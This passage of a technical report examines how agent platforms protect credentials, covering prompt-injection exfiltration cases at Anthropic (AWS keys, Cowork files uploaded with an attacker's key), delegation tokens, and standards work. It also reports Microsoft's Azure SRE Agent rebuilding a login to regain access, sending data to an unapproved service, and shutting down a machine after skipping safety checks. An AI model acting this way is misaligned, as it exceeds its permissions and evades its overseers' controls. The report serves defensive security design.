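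In an internal credential-theft exercise at Anthropic, a pasted prompt led Claude to send out an employee's Amazon Web Services (AWS) credentials in 24 of 25 runs. Anthropic concludes in its May 2026 account that only limits on the environment would have prevented this, meaning network rules that block the request and file limits that keep the credentials out of reach. The prompt remained dangerous afterward because staff shared it on Slack, which some internal agents read. When someone pointed this out, staff added a distinctive string that would show whether an agent had picked up the prompt.

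Keeping the key behind a proxy would have prevented this theft, but a similar prompt could still have led Claude to copy a database or shut down a server if the proxy accepted such requests.

### Gaps in the placeholder scheme

Managed Agents puts a placeholder in the sandbox and swaps in the real secret as a request leaves. OpenAI's hosted sandboxes do the same. The scheme works only for programs that send the secret unchanged. AWS's standard method uses the secret to compute a signature for each request, and a signature computed from a placeholder is invalid. So the scheme doesn't suit the kind of key Claude gave away in the exercise, and a developer in a hurry might put the real key in the sandbox.

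Secrets can also enter the sandbox from outside. Some services accept a long-lived secret and return a temporary token. According to Anthropic, the platform does not hide that token when it arrives, so presumably any agent with a shell could find it. Anthropic advises developers to make the exchange themselves and store the temporary token in the vault.

By default, the platform replaces the placeholder with the real key in both the headers and the body of a request. A compromised agent could presumably steal the key by posting the placeholder as a comment on an approved site. The platform would insert the real key into the outgoing comment, and anyone who could read the comment could copy it. Most services read keys from a header, so developers can usually switch off replacement in the body, which Anthropic describes as the narrower configuration.

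### Which agents can use a session's credentials

In Managed Agents, credentials belong to the whole session, but each predefined agent declares its own MCP servers. The platform matches a credential to a server by the server's URL and uses it for agents that declare that server. In Anthropic's example, a researcher agent declares the GitHub server and the lead agent doesn't, so the lead has no GitHub tool to call, whatever its model outputs.

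The limit is less clear for an agent with a shell, which could try to contact the GitHub server directly. Anthropic describes adding MCP credentials only to connections that the platform makes for a declared server, so a direct connection would presumably fail for lack of a credential, though Anthropic doesn't say so. It says the proxy accepts a token that belongs to the session, but doesn't explain whether the proxy also checks which agent is calling, or whether code in the sandbox could obtain that token. If code could obtain it and the proxy checked only the session, the separate declarations would not stop one agent from using another's service.

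A developer can restrict which hosts receive a secret stored as an environment variable and which part of the request carries it, but Anthropic describes no comparable way to restrict which agent uses it. In this respect, the secret resembles the internal key that RedAmon's containers shared.

An inline agent has no definition of its own and Anthropic gives it the orchestrator's, so a developer can't declare fewer servers for it. A developer can limit inline agents without turning them off by leaving sensitive servers out of the orchestrator's definition and declaring them only for predefined sub-agents. If GitHub were declared only for the researcher, an inline agent would have no direct access to it, although the orchestrator could still have the researcher use it.

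These declarations can also affect which hosts the other agents can reach. If a developer restricts the sandbox to a list of hosts, the platform refuses to create a session when an agent declares a server whose host isn't on the list, unless the developer has turned off that check. Adding the host satisfies the check but lets every agent with a shell contact that host. An agent without the session's credential could still use the host with a credential supplied by an attacker.

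A developer who suspects an agent during a session can withdraw the credential it uses. The platform rechecks credentials periodically, so the change takes effect without a restart, but it affects every agent using that credential.

### When the attacker supplies the key

In the other case in Anthropic's May 2026 account, an outside researcher reported that files could be sent out of Claude Cowork through `api.anthropic.com` without a stolen key. Cowork's proxy allowed traffic to that address because Cowork can't work without Anthropic's service.

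The attack started with a malicious file in the folder that the user had connected to Cowork. The file contained hidden instructions and a key to the attacker's Anthropic account. Claude followed the instructions and used the key to upload other files from the folder to that account. The proxy allowed the upload because it checked only where the traffic was going. Keeping the user's credentials out of the container could not have prevented this, because the attack didn't use them.

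Anthropic now suggests treating each entry in its list of approved domains as a "capability grant", whereas it had previously thought of the list as a filter on destinations. This is because approving a domain gives an agent access to every function there, no matter whose account the agent uses. For example, approving GitHub so that an agent can read one repository may also allow it to publish files in an attacker's repository.

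Anthropic's fix was a second proxy that intercepts traffic to its service and passes only requests carrying the session's own token, so it rejects any request Claude makes with the attacker's key. The proxy also blocks headers that could make Anthropic's servers fetch material from elsewhere.

The new proxy runs inside Cowork's virtual machine. Anthropic explains that its servers can't distinguish Cowork's requests from any other customer's, whereas the virtual machine can identify where a request started. But code that becomes root inside the machine, as in the SharedRoot attack, might be able to interfere with the proxy.

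Other services need a similar check, which takes more work than listing a domain because the proxy has to read encrypted requests and identify the account each one uses. Anthropic doesn't say whether Managed Agents blocks a request to an approved host when the request carries a key from outside the vault. An attacker wouldn't need this method against the sales-proposal team as published, because its sandbox can already connect to any host.

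### Tokens that narrow at each delegation

An attacker can do less through a proxy if the proxy's token permits less. Several proposals therefore have an agent pass on only part of its rights when it delegates. *AI Identity (2026)* calls this scope attenuation and requires each delegation to narrow the permitted actions.

Suppose the orchestrator has a token that permits a set of actions *R₀* until time *t₀*. It issues a sub-agent a token for a smaller set *R₁*, with an earlier expiry time *t₁* and the sub-agent's name as recipient. If the sub-agent delegates again, it issues a third token in the same way. For every token after the first, the service checks that:

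*Rₖ ⊆ Rₖ₋₁* and *tₖ ≤ tₖ₋₁*

It also checks that a trusted issuer signed the first token, that each token's recipient signed the next token, and that the party making the request is the last recipient. The request must fall within the last set of rights and arrive before the last expiry time. Because each set of rights lies within the one before it, no sequence of delegations can produce a right the orchestrator did not have.

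The sales-proposal team keeps its documents as files in the sandbox, where tokens can't protect them. Suppose instead that Northstar stores them in an online document service, and the user starts the job at 10:00.

| Agent | What its token permits | Expires |
|---|---|---|
| Orchestrator | Reading all nine documents and saving the proposal | 11:00 |
| Case-study picker | Reading the seven case studies | 10:30 |
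| Pricing modeler | Reading the pricing rules | 10:15 |
| Web researcher | Nothing, because it has no token | |

1. The document service gives the orchestrator's token to the harness, which keeps it outside the container.
2. When the orchestrator delegates the pricing work, the harness creates the modeler's token and signs it with the orchestrator's key.
3. The modeler asks for the pricing rules. The harness attaches both tokens and signs the request with the modeler's key.
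4. The service checks the signatures, the recipient, both sets of rights and both expiry times, then returns the rules.

If the modeler asks for a case study, the service refuses, because only the orchestrator's token covers it. The picker couldn't use a copy of the modeler's token, because it can't sign as the modeler. If someone altered the token to allow saving the proposal, its signature would no longer match. At 10:16 the service would refuse even the modeler's request for the pricing rules.

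Naming a recipient protects the token only if other agents can't use the recipient's key. If all four keys were in a shared container where every agent runs as root, a compromised picker could sign as the modeler. The harness therefore has to keep the keys outside the container and identify which agent made each call.

Someone also has to choose the smaller set of rights. A compromised orchestrator could give every sub-agent all of its own rights, and each token would still pass the checks. It's safer for the harness to take each agent's rights from a list that the developer wrote. That works for the sales-proposal team, but it's harder when the orchestrator creates new sub-agents while it runs.

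Tokens also don't protect copies of the data. Once the modeler has read the pricing rules, it could write them to the shared filesystem, where the picker could read them without a token.

### Ways to issue narrower tokens

OAuth, the standard behind most "sign in and allow access" screens, includes a procedure called token exchange. *Identity Management for Agentic AI (2025)* explains that an agent can use it to send its token to an authorization server and request a more limited one for a sub-agent. This suits a company that already runs such a server, and the server can then apply one policy to every exchange.

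*AIP (2026)*, a proposal for agent identity, objects that only the server can narrow an OAuth token, and that the narrowed token has no record of the delegations behind it. The second objection is slightly too strong, because the token-exchange standard has an optional field for listing earlier parties. However, that list is only informational and is not grounds for allowing or refusing a request.

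With a macaroon, a token design from 2014, the holder can add restrictions without contacting a server. The design uses a keyed hash, a function that combines a key and a text into a short code that nobody can compute without the key or work backward from. The issuer uses its secret *K* to compute a code for the token's identifier. Each new restriction *cᵢ* produces a new code, with the previous code as the key:

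*h₀ = H(K, identifier)*

*hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, cᵢ)*

The token contains the identifier, the restrictions and only the latest code. The orchestrator can add "pricing rules only" because it has that code. The pricing modeler can't remove the restriction, because that would require the earlier code, which it never received. The service has *K*, so it can recompute the sequence and compare the result with the code in the token.

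Whoever verifies a macaroon in this way needs the secret, and could therefore use it to create macaroons. Biscuit tokens use public-key signatures instead, so a service can check them without being able to create them. *Vouchsafe (2026)* describes a Biscuit as a series of signed blocks containing facts, rules and checks, which the service evaluates itself. With either design, a developer still has to name the recipient in the token, for example as a restriction, and the service has to check who is presenting the token.

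Researchers are now adapting these designs to agents. Google DeepMind has proposed Delegation Capability Tokens based on macaroons. AIP combines an agent's identity, its narrowed rights and the history of delegation in one token, which also has a longer form based on Biscuit. *InterSAGE (2026)* criticizes AIP for requiring each verifier to run a rule engine, and replaces the rules with sets of permitted actions that a service can intersect. These sets are simpler to check but can't express as many conditions as rules can.

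None of this was in common use by spring 2026. *AI Identity* found no widely deployed token format that records a chain of delegation a service can verify.

### Work on standards for agent identity

Using narrow tokens requires a reliable way to identify the agent holding each one. Many agents currently borrow a person's login, so an outside service can't tell whether the agent or the person acted. *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), says agents need their own identifiers and credentials, linked to the person or system that operates them. Anthropic hasn't settled whether an agent should have its own identity or act as an extension of the user, and suspects the answer is a blend. Cowork already combines the two by giving its virtual machine a limited token for each session, which can be revoked without affecting the user's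 own token.

NIST argues that organizations should start with existing standards. SPIFFE gives a running program a cryptographic identity. Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession ties a token to a key, so a thief who copies only the token can't use it. Rich Authorization Requests let a program request permission for a specific action instead of a broad category of access. Transaction Tokens are meant to carry details of an authorization along a chain of calls and narrow it at each delegation. They are the closest of the four to what a team of agents needs, but NIST describes the specification as work in progress.

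The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), a standards body, has drafts that deal more directly with agents, though these are proposals and may never become standards. One of them, HDP, records how authority passed from a person to an agent and onward, using what *InterSAGE* describes as a lightweight chain of signatures. This can help establish who authorized an action, but that doesn't limit what the next agent may do. Another draft, AIMS, was at an early stage in April 2026.

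NIST's own project has moved more slowly than the products. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) proposed it in February in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*. Their questions for the public included how to establish least privilege when nobody can fully predict an agent's actions, and how to limit the damage after a prompt injection. The first phase would cover agents inside an organization but not external agents from untrusted sources. That scope fits a team like Northstar's, though it does not specifically mention sub-agents that share a container.

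The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the notice for a November 10 talk. The notice still described the demonstration project as planned. Meanwhile, NIST (2026) finalized general guidelines in September on protecting tokens from misuse, and Booth and colleagues published *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026) in October.

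### Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent

Microsoft has gone further than most in limiting what each credential can do. Its Azure SRE (site reliability engineering) Agent investigates and repairs faults in companies' cloud systems. In *If you want a secure AI agent, start restricting its environment* (Mehta and Agarwal, 2026), two Microsoft engineers describe a year of running the agent and four incidents, none involving an attacker, that changed its design.

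In the first case, the agent's temporary GitHub token expired during an early test. The agent read the harness's source code, rebuilt the login procedure, and asked a researcher to complete the login. It then saved the new tokens to its filesystem. The harness was supposed to control the agent's access, but it ran where the agent could read its code.

In the second incident, the agent had to interpret a screenshot but couldn't read images, so it uploaded the screenshot to a free text-recognition service it found on the internet. The screenshot was a test image, but it could have been a customer's data. In the third, the agent found a password or key that a customer had left in a code repository. It included the credential in its written findings and stored it in memory with a reminder not to use it.

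Microsoft responded by moving the harness out and giving each agent a small virtual machine for its commands, with outgoing connections blocked by default. When a program in the machine needs a credential, it receives a handle, which a proxy exchanges for the real credential as the request leaves. Each handle works once, for one tool call, one destination and one approved operation. If the agent is allowed to push to one repository, the proxy won't supply the credential for another repository or a public page on the same site.

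This is much more restrictive than a placeholder that works throughout a session, because a handle left in a shared file would be useless to another agent after the call ended. Microsoft's *Security overview* also says that each tool call starts a new process and that the system ends this process and any others it started, so an attacker's program shouldn't keep running between calls. The handles may not prevent the Cowork attack, though, because an attacker who supplies a key for an approved site doesn't need a handle. Microsoft doesn't say whether the proxy would reject that key.

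The handles also don't protect secrets that arrive as data. A permitted command might return a connection string, or a log might contain a password. In the third incident, the secret had already spread to memory, sub-agents and investigation notes. Microsoft is testing a filter that removes recognized secrets from tool output before the model reads it.

Several people can share one Azure SRE Agent, which creates another opportunity for a confused deputy. Someone with few rights might get the agent to use its greater ones, or plant something in its memory that later affects an administrator's session. Microsoft's rule is that the system may narrow the caller's authority but the agent must never widen it. The caller's role determines which tools, memory and credentials are available in the session. If the agent's own identity lacks a permission, Microsoft says the agent can temporarily use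 a person's permissions, but only a user with the agent's administrator role can authorize this. The separation therefore still depends on that administrator reading the request.

Microsoft acknowledges that it found holes in these controls. An agent could carry out a blocked action by a route that skipped the check, and an MCP server could quietly expand what its tools did after an administrator had approved it. The second hole would undermine narrow tokens too, since a token for one tool allows more when the tool does more. Microsoft's account is good evidence of how the earlier design failed, but it provides little evidence of how well the new one works because it includes no figures for how often the controls stop harmful actions or interrupt useful ones.

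### Misuse within the permitted scope

No credential check would have stopped the fourth incident. The agent was supposed to complete five safety checks before shutting down a virtual machine and releasing its computing resources. In one run, it had finished three when the logging service stopped working. It matched the situation to an earlier one in its memory where the shutdown had been safe, and went ahead. The agent had permission for the operation, and even a token limited to that one machine would have allowed it.

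Microsoft normally requires a person to approve changes and blocks deletions, but this action took a route that the approval policy didn't cover. Microsoft is now building a separate guard that checks the operation, its target, and whether the evidence supporting the operation is current. Low-risk actions would go ahead, and the rest would wait for a person. Microsoft says this is the least settled part of its design. It compares the guard to Claude Code's auto mode, which misses about one in six of the actions it should catch.

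A fixed rule would have been enough in this case. The harness could have withheld the token until a program had recorded five successful checks. Developers can write such a rule when they know the conditions beforehand and a program can test them. It would be much harder to write one for an agent investigating an unfamiliar fault, because the evidence the agent needs depends on what it finds.

Northstar's pricing modeler has a similar problem. Its token lets it read the pricing rules because its work requires them. The document service can't determine whether the modeler will use the rules to calculate a quote or copy them into its report. If it copies them, the orchestrator could then save them in the proposal, because the orchestrator's token permits that.

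The developer could reduce the harm by having the service return a price for a given seat count and usage tier, instead of letting the modeler read the rules. A compromised modeler could then reveal prices but not the whole sheet. It might still reconstruct the discount rules by asking for hundreds of quotes, so the token should also limit the number of requests to two or three, which would be enough for this proposal.
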